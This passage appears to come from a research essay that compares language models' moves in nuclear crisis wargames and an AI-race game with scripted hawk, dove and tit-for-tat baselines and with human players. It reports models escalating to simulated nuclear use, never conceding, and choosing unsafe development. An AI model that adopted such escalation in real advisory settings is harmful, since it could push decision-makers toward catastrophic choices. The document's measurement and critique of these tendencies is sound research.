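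The models made about 650 moves and never chose any of the eight conceding rungs, which range from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne calls this alarming and suggests that training may make escalation learnable but not capitulation, or that the models regard any concession as fatal to their reputation. There may be a simpler explanation, because the engine gives territory to whoever is on the higher rung, so a concession gains nothing. Against opponents who never concede, a hawk, a level-copying tit-for-tat and a dove that holds the starting line would all make no concessions either. The models do differ from that dove in how often they chose the starting line, returning to it only 45 times, in about 7% of their moves.

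### What the deadline changed

GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games, a rise from 0% to 75%. If its six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Its opponents also differed. Three of the four open-ended games were against Claude, which won all its open-ended games, while five of the eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest player.

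There is much stronger evidence that GPT-5.2's moves changed under a deadline than that its results did. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six open-ended games and in all eight deadline games. If the deadline had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in the games with a deadline, but those games also had different stories. Payne's open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In two of the deadline scenarios, players read that hesitation means annihilation (First Strike) or that "all options must be considered" (Regime Survival). Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from the Resource scenario, a contest over mining rights in which nobody's survival is at stake. GPT-5.2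 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, and in one of them its reasoning on the last turn was that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

### Three explanations for the escalation

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that language models struggle to de-escalate because of the text they are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while the doubts officials express in private seldom appear in training data. Rivera and colleagues proposed a similar explanation in 2024 and said it needed testing.

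Payne's own hypothesis is about a later stage of training, when companies train models on human ratings of their answers. Payne suggests that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but only up to a threshold, which a looming defeat can push it past. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as arguing nearly the reverse, that such training produces escalation.

The two ideas are compatible, and GPT-4-Base fits both. It was trained on text but not on ratings, and it was by far the most violent of the five models. However, it was also bad at following instructions. One of its stated reasons for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it", which shows little influence from Schelling or Kahn.

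League and Dawson attribute escalation to how the game is set up. They set two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, against each other in a border dispute and let the players choose their own aims. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations, but the crisis ended without war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and this time nuclear weapons were used.

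They played each version only a few times, which they say is too few to decide between the explanations. Their game also differed from Payne's because it let players write their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They propose an experiment with one fixed model and one scenario that varies both the objectives and the move format over a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, each main comparison would be between two groups of 150 games. If about half the games escalate, that is enough to detect a difference of roughly 16 percentage points, so the experiment should detect an effect as large as the one they describe.

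Scripted policies could make the results easier to interpret in the half of this experiment that uses a list of moves. Hawk, dove and tit-for-tat policies ignore any objective in the briefing, but a new objective changes a calculating policy's payoffs and so may change its best move. A model that holds back until it is told to win is behaving like the calculating policy, and it would be odd to call that a built-in bias towards escalation.

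Neither the rules of the game nor the training text can fully explain how far the models escalate. In Payne's Alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached the strategic threat level in a game of 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 got no further than nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though the states, the escalation ladder and the briefing were the same. All three models were also presumably trained on much the same text. With one game per pairing, some of the difference could be luck, but GPT-5.2 was also restrained in most of its other open-ended games.

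Instructions matter at least as much as the choice of model. Hogan and Brennen's hawk personas fought in 14 of 20 runs, while their dove personas fought in one. Prompts can also be used to reduce escalation, as in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). That paper points out that the speed and lack of emotion often praised in AI may be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders need to slow down and imagine the other side's position. To judge such a prompt, a researcher would need to know how often the dove policy escalates in the same role, since a prompt is unlikely to push the model's rate much below that.

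Chupilkin varies the structure of the game instead. In the baseline, two agents attack or wait. Other versions add more players, a known final period or messages. The hawk and the dove would play every version the same way, so any change in the models' attack rate would reflect how they respond to the structure. That is cleaner evidence on this question than a comparison between two different simulations.

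### One decision instead of a game

Touchent's experiment removes the opponent's reactions. Alpha has nuclear weapons and Beta has none. After nine fixed rounds, the model advises Alpha on the last move of the game. The options run from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch that wins immediately and that Beta cannot respond to. Alpha is losing badly in one scenario, level in another and far ahead in the third. Nine models made this decision 30 times per scenario in each of four languages.

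All the scripts' choices are easy to work out here. The hawk launches and the dove doesn't. Tit-for-tat doesn't launch either, because Beta can never go above 8. For the calculating policy, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, let launching carry a cost c, and let p be the chance of winning without it. The policy launches if

1 − c > p

When Alpha is losing, p is close to 0 and only a very high cost would prevent a launch, but when Alpha is far ahead, p is close to 1 and a small cost would be enough to prevent one.

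These are the launch rates with English prompts, in percent:

| Player | Losing | Level | Far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 10 | 33 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 is indistinguishable from the hawk or from a calculating policy that assigns no penalty to launching. Opus looks like a calculating policy with a substantial penalty, since it launches when, and only when, it would otherwise lose. Haiku doesn't fit any calculating policy because it launched more often when level (10 times) than when losing (3 times), though the difference could partly be chance.

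The Claude models launched less often in Japanese than in English. Sonnet's rate in the level scenario fell from 93% to 17%, and Opus's rate when losing fell from 90% to 43%. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when far ahead, while the models that nearly always launched in English did so in every language. In a follow-up with Sonnet in the far-ahead scenario, Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to reason only in a given language. Sonnet launched 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese and 93% when told to reason in English. It had launched 40% of the time without any such instruction, so the instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

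*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes NDM Bench, which also uses questions instead of a game. Experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of which are about escalation. In those 76, a model advises a real nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

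The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers, and nuclear use in under 2%. A script that picks at random would choose these 40% and 20% of the time, so all eight models are much more cautious than chance. This is a weak test of caution, but few crisis simulations report it.

Much of the gap between NDM Bench's figure of under 2% and Payne's 95% arises because the first counts answers and the second counts games. An average game in Payne's tournament has about 31 moves. If each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one. Payne lists 28 moves at the tactical level or above that were followed by another turn, and moves on the last turn of a game could add at most 42, so between about 4% and 11% of all moves were at that level. This is perhaps two to six times the rate in NDM Bench, while the headline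 figures differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

The rest of the gap could have several causes. A player in Payne's game may be about to lose, and its opponent may already have used nuclear weapons. The two studies also tested different sets of models, although both included GPT-5.2. In NDM Bench, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, and GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4 percentage points more often. Dramatic wording alone is therefore less likely to explain the model's change under Payne's deadlines, and a position that worsens each turn may have a larger effect.

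The name of the state had a larger effect than the added sentences. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. A script that ignores names would show no gap. Jensen and colleagues point out that the gap isn't necessarily a bias, because real states have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited those doctrines. Because the name matters, results from invented countries, as in Payne's game, may not carry over to real ones.

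The NDM Bench results most relevant to games come from repeating the same prompt. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. When answers vary this much, one game per pairing and scenario is weak evidence of what would happen the next time. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) warns against using the benchmark to rank models for nuclear decision support.

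### A proposed test: the four scripts in Payne's game

Nobody seems to have run the test described here. The results below are calculated from Payne's published rules, with some simplifying assumptions. Questions that depend on a live opponent remain unanswered. Payne has released the code, so the test is feasible.

A script would play one side and a language model the other. Players announce an intention before they act, so each script needs a rule for its announcements. The simplest rule is to announce the move it will actually make. The engine sets a player's accident rate at 5%, 10% or 15% according to the risk of miscalculation that the player reports. Scripts don't report this risk, so the researcher has to choose a rate for them. The calculations below use 10% and assume that accidents of one, two and three rungs are equally likely.

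If the dove always returns to the starting line, which is 0 on the engine's scale, it gains territory only when the opponent goes below 0, and no model ever did. The dove could still win if the opponent surrendered, or if the dove started with a small lead, as some games allow, and the opponent also stayed at 0 until time ran out. Both are unlikely, so a dove loses nearly every game, whatever the story. Some of GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games may also result from the way this engine penalises restraint, which makes them weak evidence of poor judgement.

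**How often does a hawk trigger nuclear use?** A hawk that jumps straight to the top does so on turn 1. A hawk that climbs one rung per turn has eleven conventional rungs to get through first. It announces that nuclear weapons are under consideration on turn 12 and reaches tactical use on turn 16. Before that, only an accident can carry it over the line:

| Scenario | Turns | Chance that the climbing hawk reaches tactical use |
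|---|---|---|
| **Standoff** | 12 | 0% |
| **Resource, First Strike** | 15 | 19% |
| **Regime Survival** | 20 | 100% |
| **Open-ended scenarios** | 40 | 100% |

These figures assume that nobody wins before time runs out, so the actual figures would be lower. GPT-5.2 played two games in each of the four deadline scenarios and reached tactical use in all eight. The climbing hawk would reach it in fewer than three of those games on average. When the models played against themselves, Gemini reached the nuclear rungs on turn 1, Claude on turn 4 and GPT-5.2 on turn 6, all long before turn 12. The climbing hawk is therefore too slow to serve as an upper limit in this game. A hawk that plays two rungs above the opponent's last move might be a better one.

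Two copies of tit-for-tat that start at 0 stay there, because accidents happen only from the first nuclear rung upwards, and a player has to choose that rung first. Once a crisis has brought two players that copy each other's level exactly to that rung, accidents alone can carry them to tactical use, four rungs higher, because the accidents accumulate without cancelling out. The chance that at least one player reaches tactical use is about 59% within 15 turns and about 98% within 40.

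Accidents occurred on 46 turns in Payne's tournament, across 18 of the 21 games. The engine notified the affected model that its escalation had been unintended, but no model passed this on to its opponent, and opponents tended to interpret the accident as aggression. In this respect the models did no better than a script with no way to explain an accident. Running tit-for-tat with and without accidents would show how much escalation unexplained accidents can produce.

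**Does a deadline change the calculating policy's best move?** That depends on payoffs that the engine doesn't supply. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. A nuclear strike wins with probability s and costs c, the opponent retaliates with probability r, retaliation costs d, and holding back wins with probability h. With turns still to come, the policy strikes if

s − c − r × d > h

On the last turn, no time is left for retaliation, so the term r × d disappears. If the player is also well behind, h falls to about 0 and the condition becomes s > c.

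Suppose s = 0.6, c = 0.3, d = 0.5 and, for an open-ended game, h = 0.2. In Payne's tournament, the opponent failed to de-escalate after 24 of 28 nuclear moves, which suggests an r of about 0.86. In the open-ended game, the policy holds back because striking is worth 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.43 = −0.13 and holding back is worth 0.2. On the last turn before a deadline, the same policy with the same values strikes, because striking is worth 0.3 and holding back is worth nothing.

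If c and d are both zero, the policy strikes with or without a deadline. A player that cares only about winning would therefore be aggressive in both kinds of game, as Claude was. GPT-5.2's pattern fits a player that gives real but limited weight to avoiding nuclear war. A single set of preferences may therefore explain both sides of the model Payne calls "Jekyll and Hyde". This can be checked against the existing records, which include the territory balance on every turn. The policy in this example would use nuclear weapons when it is behind and time is short, and hardly ever when it is ahead. If GPT-5.2 also used them early in a game or while leading, this explanation fails.

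Seven scenarios, both seats and 20 seeds make 280 games for each player tested, so testing one language model and four scripts against a single opponent would take 1,400 games. That is not an unusually large number. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games in a simulated dispute over Greenland. If about half the games involve nuclear use, 280 games per player are enough to detect a difference of roughly 12 percentage points, and fewer games would be enough if matching the seeds makes the comparison more precise. The researcher should record both the move each player chose and the move the engine carried out, so that accidents are never counted as decisions.

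## People and states as a second reference point

Comparing a model with a hawk script can show that the model is less warlike than a player that always escalates, but evidence about people is needed to tell whether a person in the same position would have held back more. Psychologists were already pairing people with scripts by 1960, and political scientists later sorted the behaviour of states in real crises into types that resemble the four scripts. More recently, researchers have given people and language models the same scenarios.

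### People who unknowingly played against scripts

*The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (Keiffer and Deutsch, 1967) reports an experiment in which 192 people chose between "red" and "green" in several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the standard version, mutual cooperation earned each player 10 cents and mutual defection cost each player 10. A lone defector gained 20 cents while the other player lost 20. Participants expected to meet a new person every 30 trials and waited between series while the experimenter supposedly connected their response box to someone else's. In fact, they faced a script in 90 of the 120 trials.

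Keiffer and Deutsch called the scripts unconditional benevolence, conditional benevolence and unconditional malevolence, but they are exactly the dove, tit-for-tat and the hawk. In the standard version, people cooperated in these percentages of trials:

| Script | First ten trials | Last ten trials | All thirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 82 | 72 |
| **Hawk** | 45 | 18 | 27 |

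Keiffer and Deutsch attribute the pattern to what people can learn from each script. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection. The dove rewards whatever choice a person starts with, so nobody has a reason to change. The number of cooperative choices against it ranged from 1 to 30 out of 30.

Keiffer and Deutsch analysed only the first 30 trials, because the scripts people had already met strongly affected their later play. This left only six people per script. The variation between people implies a standard error of about 4.4 choices for the difference between two such groups. The gap between tit-for-tat (21.7 cooperative choices) and the hawk (8.0) is about three times that, but the gap between tit-for-tat and the dove (17.2) could easily be chance. Tit-for-tat also drew more cooperation than the dove in five of the six versions of the game, which is better evidence in its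 favour.

The sixth version displayed the standard payoffs differently. Green gave the chooser 10 cents and the other person nothing, while red gave the chooser 20 cents and took 30 from the other person. People now cooperated with the dove 26.2 times out of 30, perhaps because choosing red looked so greedy. With a third display of the same payoffs, they cooperated with it only 5.7 times, so it seems that layout can change people's behaviour as well as GPT-5.2's.

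Scripts made this analysis possible. In the other 30 trials, people actually played each other, and Keiffer and Deutsch excluded those trials from the main analysis because each person's choices depended on their partner's.

With a script as the partner, a researcher can also calculate what a person ought to do. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had 41 young West Germans play against a computer, this time knowingly. The computer copied their last move with probability p and otherwise did the opposite. Cooperating cost the player 3 pfennigs in the current round but raised the chance that the computer would cooperate in the next from 1 − p to p, and the computer's cooperation was worth 8 pfennigs. Cooperation therefore pays if

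8 × (2p − 1) > 3, or p > 11/16

Pool and Grofman set p to 5/8 in some games and 7/8 in others, one on each side of this threshold. A calculating policy given p would never cooperate at 5/8 and would cooperate in every round but the last at 7/8. People cooperated in 30.3% of rounds at 5/8 and 48.5% at 7/8. Of the 41 players, 35 cooperated more at 7/8, but the overall difference was far smaller than the policy's. Players who received a hint that the computer's strategy might depend on their own moves cooperated more at both settings, although cooperating at 5/8 lost them money.

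By 1971 there were enough experiments with scripted partners to fill a 35-page review, Oskamp's *Effects of programmed strategies on cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Pool and Grofman call the review comprehensive and take it as evidence that researchers knew almost nothing about how reliably a script has to reciprocate. The few studies of this question compared very different rates of reciprocation, such as 50% and 100%, and found more cooperation at the higher one. *Elicitation of Cooperation by Retaliatory and Nonretaliatory Strategies in a Mixed-Motive Game* (1973) describes the evidence on pacifist and retaliatory scripts as unclear because comparisons were confounded and designs were inadequate.

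The 1967 figures can be roughly compared with those for the small DeepSeek-R1 model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested, since those games also had 30 rounds. In the last ten rounds, the model's average probability of cooperating was 2% against the dove and 27% against tit-for-tat, compared with 58% and 82% for people. In Affonso's shorter games, Anthropic's leading models cooperated with the dove every time. The payoffs and instructions differed, so the comparison is far from matched, but neither kind of model seems to treat a dove as people typically did.

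None of these experiments had anything like an escalation ladder. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues came closer by letting pairs of students choose a level of cooperation from 0 to 20. Half of the pairs played a disarmament version in which they converted missiles into factories. After 55 rounds, 26 of the 64 pairs had settled close to full cooperation, 17 close to none, and 21 somewhere in between, so an average over all the pairs would describe few of them well.

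Pilisuk and colleagues gave the students five personality and attitude measures, and average scores on these measures did not differ significantly between the three groups. One student who actively campaigned for disarmament kept rearming at the partner's expense, and later explained that the chance of a large gain was too good to miss.

### States that reciprocate

Real crises have no payoff table, so political scientists have to work from what states did. Leng and Wheeler (1979), in *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, classified strategies in twenty serious twentieth-century disputes as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing or trial-and-error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bullying opponent. They suggest that reciprocating lets a state save face and fits a universal norm of reciprocity.

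A state has to avoid two failures to succeed by this measure. A hawk tends to fail by causing wars and a dove by accepting defeats, whereas Axelrod's tournaments simply added up points. The four types also match the four scripts only loosely:

| Type | Nearest script | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bullying** | Hawk | A bully can stop once the other side complies, or back down if it resists |
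| **Reciprocating** | Tit-for-tat | A state can also make threats, offers and promises, and need not open peacefully |
| **Appeasing** | Dove | An appeaser makes offers, while a dove may simply hold the starting line |
| **Trial-and-error** | Calculating policy | Keeping what works requires no beliefs about the opponent, so Pavlov is probably closer |

The mismatch between bullies and hawks matters most. Reciprocating could not have worked against true hawks, because anyone who faces a hawk must either fight or give way. At least some of the bullying states must therefore have backed down when they met resistance, like the bully in Maynard Smith and Price's animal contests. A simulation whose only aggressive script is a hawk would make reciprocity look worse than it was in these disputes.

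How a state reciprocates also seems to matter. Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, links success to showing resolve before taking cooperative initiatives, combining firmness with flexibility, and communicating intentions openly. Tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, before it has shown resolve, and does not communicate its intentions. A script closer to Leng's findings would hold its starting position on the escalation ladder, match the opponent's first escalation, announce that it will come down if the opponent does, and then go down one rung itself.

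This advice draws on both sides of an older argument. *Influence Strategies*, a chapter of Leng's *Interstate Crisis Behavior, 1816–1980* (1993), traces the argument to two books of the early 1960s. Thomas Schelling treated conflicts between states as games of strategy, and later strategists in that tradition recommended coercion that proves a state's resolve. Charles Osgood proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union reduce tension through a series of conciliatory steps, each inviting one in return.

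States choose their own strategies, so these findings don't prove that reciprocating caused the good outcomes. Leng finds that the states most likely to reciprocate are democracies that are defending the status quo or have just changed it in their favour. Such a state may succeed mainly because it needs only to keep what it has.

In an invented example, defenders succeed in 80% of disputes and challengers in 40%, whatever strategy they use. If 80% of reciprocators but only 20% of bullies are defenders, reciprocators succeed 72% of the time and bullies 48%, a gap of 24 points even though strategy has no effect. A dispute that was already going well can also make a state's strategy look reciprocal, because a state whose opponent concedes early can easily return the concession.

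Keiffer and Deutsch avoided both problems by assigning the scripts at random, though their players risked only a few cents. A crisis simulation can do the same by giving a reciprocating script to defenders and challengers equally often. The result would show the strategy's effect in that simulation, which may differ from its effect in the disputes that Leng and Wheeler studied.

### National security experts in a US-China wargame

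In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave teams of national security experts and several OpenAI models the same simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, each team recommends when US forces may fire and how they may use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties. In the second move, the team plans a response to China, which either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo. The experts and the models never play each other, and a team's first choices don't affect what happens next.

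The number of participants depends on the version of the study. The version that Lamparth and colleagues published at a 2024 conference has half as many experts as the expanded one:

| | Conference version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | 107, in 21 teams | 214, in 48 teams |
| **GPT-3.5 matched people on** | 13 of 21 actions | 16 of 21 |
| **GPT-4 matched people on** | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
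| **GPT-4o matched people on** | Not tested | 9 of 21 |
| **Models affected by the weapon's accuracy** | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None |

A "match" means only that the model and the experts did not differ significantly in how often they chose an action, so it can also result from too little data. A match is also not a sign of good judgement, since GPT-3.5 had the most matches and was the most confrontational of the three models. In the conference version, telling the teams the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, raised the share of games in which GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels by 17 percentage points.

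Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of some simulated teams as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description made a significant difference for any model, whereas a scripted dove in the same role would never have fired. Hogan and Brennen's personas, however, did change how often war broke out. This may be because Hogan and Brennen gave each leader a goal, while Lamparth and colleagues described six people and had a single model write their whole discussion, in which they hardly ever disagreed.

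Lamparth and colleagues also measured consistency. Of the expert teams that chose de-escalation in the first move, 65% were aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. But they classify 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending and gathering intelligence, so even a cautious team could fall into that category. It would help to know how often a script that picks at random would too.

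An earlier wargame gave nearly the opposite impression of models. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a team of people and an AI separately advised the United States against a China played by other people. The human advisers were consistently more aggressive than the AI. China backed down against them but invaded Taiwan in the final turn against the AI. The human team and the AI each played only one game, and the people playing China knew which decisions came from the AI. Still, the AI was more cautious and its game ended in an invasion, which shows why a comparison needs to include outcomes as well as moves.

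### Students and six models over two rounds

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, March 2026) compared six current models with groups of students in four teaching simulations, three about international tension and one about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, a group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude closest. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. However, the second-round agreement is about what chance would produce, since picking at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

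The fall in agreement may be due more to missing information than to how models think. The students saw and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. Under the published prompt, a model chose for every country in both rounds at once, so it had no results to respond to.

Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. If the models had seen no results, they can't have been reacting to what the other countries did. They may have expected the crisis to worsen, or the second menu may simply have contained harsher options. A script that picks at random would be an easy way to check, since any rise in its severity would have to come from the menu.

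### People and models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, studied a race between two companies developing AI. The race tempts companies to take risks to get ahead, much as a crisis simulation does. Each round, a company chooses safe development and advances 1 step, or unsafe development and advances 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in that round. After the fifth round and every later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending. The leader then wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are level. A winner can still lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

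Pham and colleagues compared seven models, each in 60 seats, with 340 people from an earlier experiment. They also sorted the human players into four types and assigned each model's players to the nearest type. The table gives percentages and leaves out two less common types and one model:

| Player | Unsafe choices in first five rounds | Cautious type | Aggressive or reciprocating type |
|---|---|---|---|
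| **People** | 56 | 39 | 50 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17 | 99 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22 | 78 | 21 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54 | 52 | 33 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73 | 2 | 78 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83 | 0 | 83 |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as that of people, but the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person did next and hardly helped to predict what GPT-5.4-nano did. Claude Opus 5's average of 33% is also misleading. The model chose unsafe development nearly always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so the average combines hawk-like and dove-like behavior.

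Most of the models play a narrower range of strategies than people, as the title of the study implies. But the study compares 340 different people with repeated runs of one model. If one person played the race 60 times, the results might look narrow too. The seven models also differed widely from one another, ranging from 17% to 83% unsafe.

This study uses scripts only as a theoretical benchmark. In an evolutionary model with a hawk, a dove, tit-for-tat and a version of tit-for-tat that opens aggressively, the predicted rate of unsafe choices falls from 98% to 2% as the maximum risk rises from 60% to 90%. The experiment with people found no clear difference between those two conditions, although anyone who defined sensible play by the scripts alone would have expected a large one.

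The aggressive version of tit-for-tat is a useful addition to the usual scripts. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, two players who always choose safe development each score 59 points. Against a dove, the aggressive version chooses unsafe development only in the first round, which is enough to win the whole prize. Its risk of losing everything is only 10%, so its expected score is 99 points. A hawk would also finish ahead of the dove, but with a 90% risk of losing everything, its expected score would be 12 points.

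Here, changing a model's persona from the most cautious to the most daring raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, the human players' scores on a risk-taking test with real money at stake had almost no correlation with how they played (−0.015). Pilisuk and colleagues also had little success predicting play from personality. A model with a "pacifist" prompt is therefore a poor stand-in for a pacifist, whether the label has no effect on its play, as in the Taiwan wargame, or almost completely determines it.

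### What people add to scripts, and scripts to people

Suppose a model uses nuclear weapons in 20% of its games, while the dove does so in 0% and the hawk in 100%. Compared with the scripts, the model looks fairly restrained. But if experienced officials use nuclear weapons in 2% of the same games, the model is ten times as likely to use them as the officials are, and if the officials use them in 40%, it is half as likely. Scripts can't supply the officials' rate, and neither can more games between models, which, as a commentary in War on the Rocks puts it, provide data on models and not on the human behaviour behind conflict.

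The number also depends on which people take part. Students playing for cents, business students in a class and national security experts may all behave differently, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their experts lean towards a US perspective. The 17 pairs of students who ended up in near-total defection also show that normal human behaviour is not necessarily wise.

Scripts have strengths that human players lack. A scripted hawk can't misunderstand the instructions, and it will make the same moves next year. People remember the last game, which is why Keiffer and Deutsch had to set aside three quarters of their trials. Scripts can also separate explanations that human data can't. In the AI race, Claude Opus 5 usually did what its opponent had just done, but the opponent was another instance of the same model facing the same risk, so both may have been responding to the risk.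 A model that copies its opponent would play differently against a hawk than against a dove, while one that responds only to the risk would play the same way against both.

The 1960s design combines both kinds of reference point and would also work for crises. People and models would each face the same hawk, dove and tit-for-tat scripts on the same escalation ladder, and each person would play only once. If players varied as much as they did in Keiffer and Deutsch's study, detecting as large a difference between tit-for-tat and the dove as that study found would take about 46 people per script, instead of the six it had.

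## What a model's moves reveal about its strategy

Once a model and the scripts have played the same matched games, a researcher can place the model's result on a scale between the dove's and the hawk's:

score = (model's result − dove's result) / (hawk's result − dove's result)

The dove scores 0 and the hawk 1. In the earlier example with accidents, this formula turned an 80% escalation rate into 0.43.

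### One score, several strategies

Suppose the result is the highest rung a player reaches in each game. The dove stays on rung 0 and the hawk always gets to rung 10. Three very different models can then have the same score:

| Model | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| **Hawk in half the games** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Copies its opponents** | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 |

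If the nuclear rungs start at 7, the steady model never uses nuclear weapons, while the other two use them in half their games. The model that copies its opponents uses them only because its opponents went that high, and it would score close to 0 against doves. A study that reports the score should also report how much it varies between games and who the opponents were.

A model that acts as a hawk in half its games may be choosing at random or responding to something in the scenario. Repeating each scenario several times would show which. For example, Claude Opus 5's middling average in the AI race reflected the level of risk, not chance.

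The scale also magnifies errors when the two scripts are close together. If the dove escalates in 65% of games and the hawk in 100%, an error of 5 percentage points in the model's rate moves its score by 0.14. The score can exceed 1. In the deadline games of Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 would score nearly 3 if the slow hawk, which climbs one rung per turn, marked the top of the scale.

### Planting a defection

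Labels can be as ambiguous as scores. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) repeats Payne's description of Claude as a "calculating hawk", which combines two scripts that can behave differently. If retaliation becomes damaging enough, a calculating policy stops escalating, while a hawk continues. To find out which script the model more closely resembles, a researcher has to put it in a situation where the two would make different moves.

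The dove and tit-for-tat pose the same problem, since no number of peaceful rounds can separate them. The researcher can instead plant a defection, by using a scripted opponent that cooperates in every round except the fourth:

| Player | Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent** | Cooperate | **Defect** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Dove** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
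| **Tit-for-tat** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **Grim trigger** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Hawk** | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

Round 5 separates the dove from tit-for-tat, and round 6 separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger. One game is not enough to identify a dove, because a generous tit-for-tat player that forgives a third of defections would sometimes look like one. If the model lets the defection pass in three separate games, the chance that such a player would have done the same is 1 in 27.

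On an escalation ladder, a model might ignore a planted step of one rung but answer a step of three, so a single planted step could make it look like either a dove or tit-for-tat, depending on the step's size. Games with planted moves shouldn't count towards the model's ordinary escalation rate, because the researcher provoked the model.

### How much ten moves can show

Language models seldom follow any script exactly, so the comparison has to allow for errors. Suppose each script makes the wrong move 5% of the time, independently in each round. A model plays ten rounds, and nine of its moves fit tit-for-tat while five fit the hawk. The probability of exactly this record is:

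- under tit-for-tat: 0.95⁹ × 0.05 ≈ 0.03
- under the hawk: 0.95⁵ × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00000024

The ratio between them is (0.95/0.05)⁴ = 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1 in favour of tit-for-tat. The exponent is 4 because tit-for-tat fits four more moves than the hawk does. The ratio falls to 6,561 to 1 if the assumed error rate is 10% instead of 5%, and to 256 to 1 if it is 20%.

Even the larger number, 130,000, doesn't show that the model plays tit-for-tat, because most of it comes from how badly the hawk fits. A player that chose each move by tossing a coin would produce this record with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Tit-for-tat fits only about 32 times better than the coin, while the hawk fits about 4,000 times worse.

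More data can make this problem worse. If the same proportions hold over 20 games of ten rounds, the ratio in favour of tit-for-tat exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. But tit-for-tat now fails to predict 20 moves, when a 5% error rate would produce about 10, and a gap that large would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. If all 20 are defections in the last round of a game, they are probably part of the model's strategy, which is to cooperate until its opponent can no longer retaliate, as a calculating policy would against tit-for-tat.

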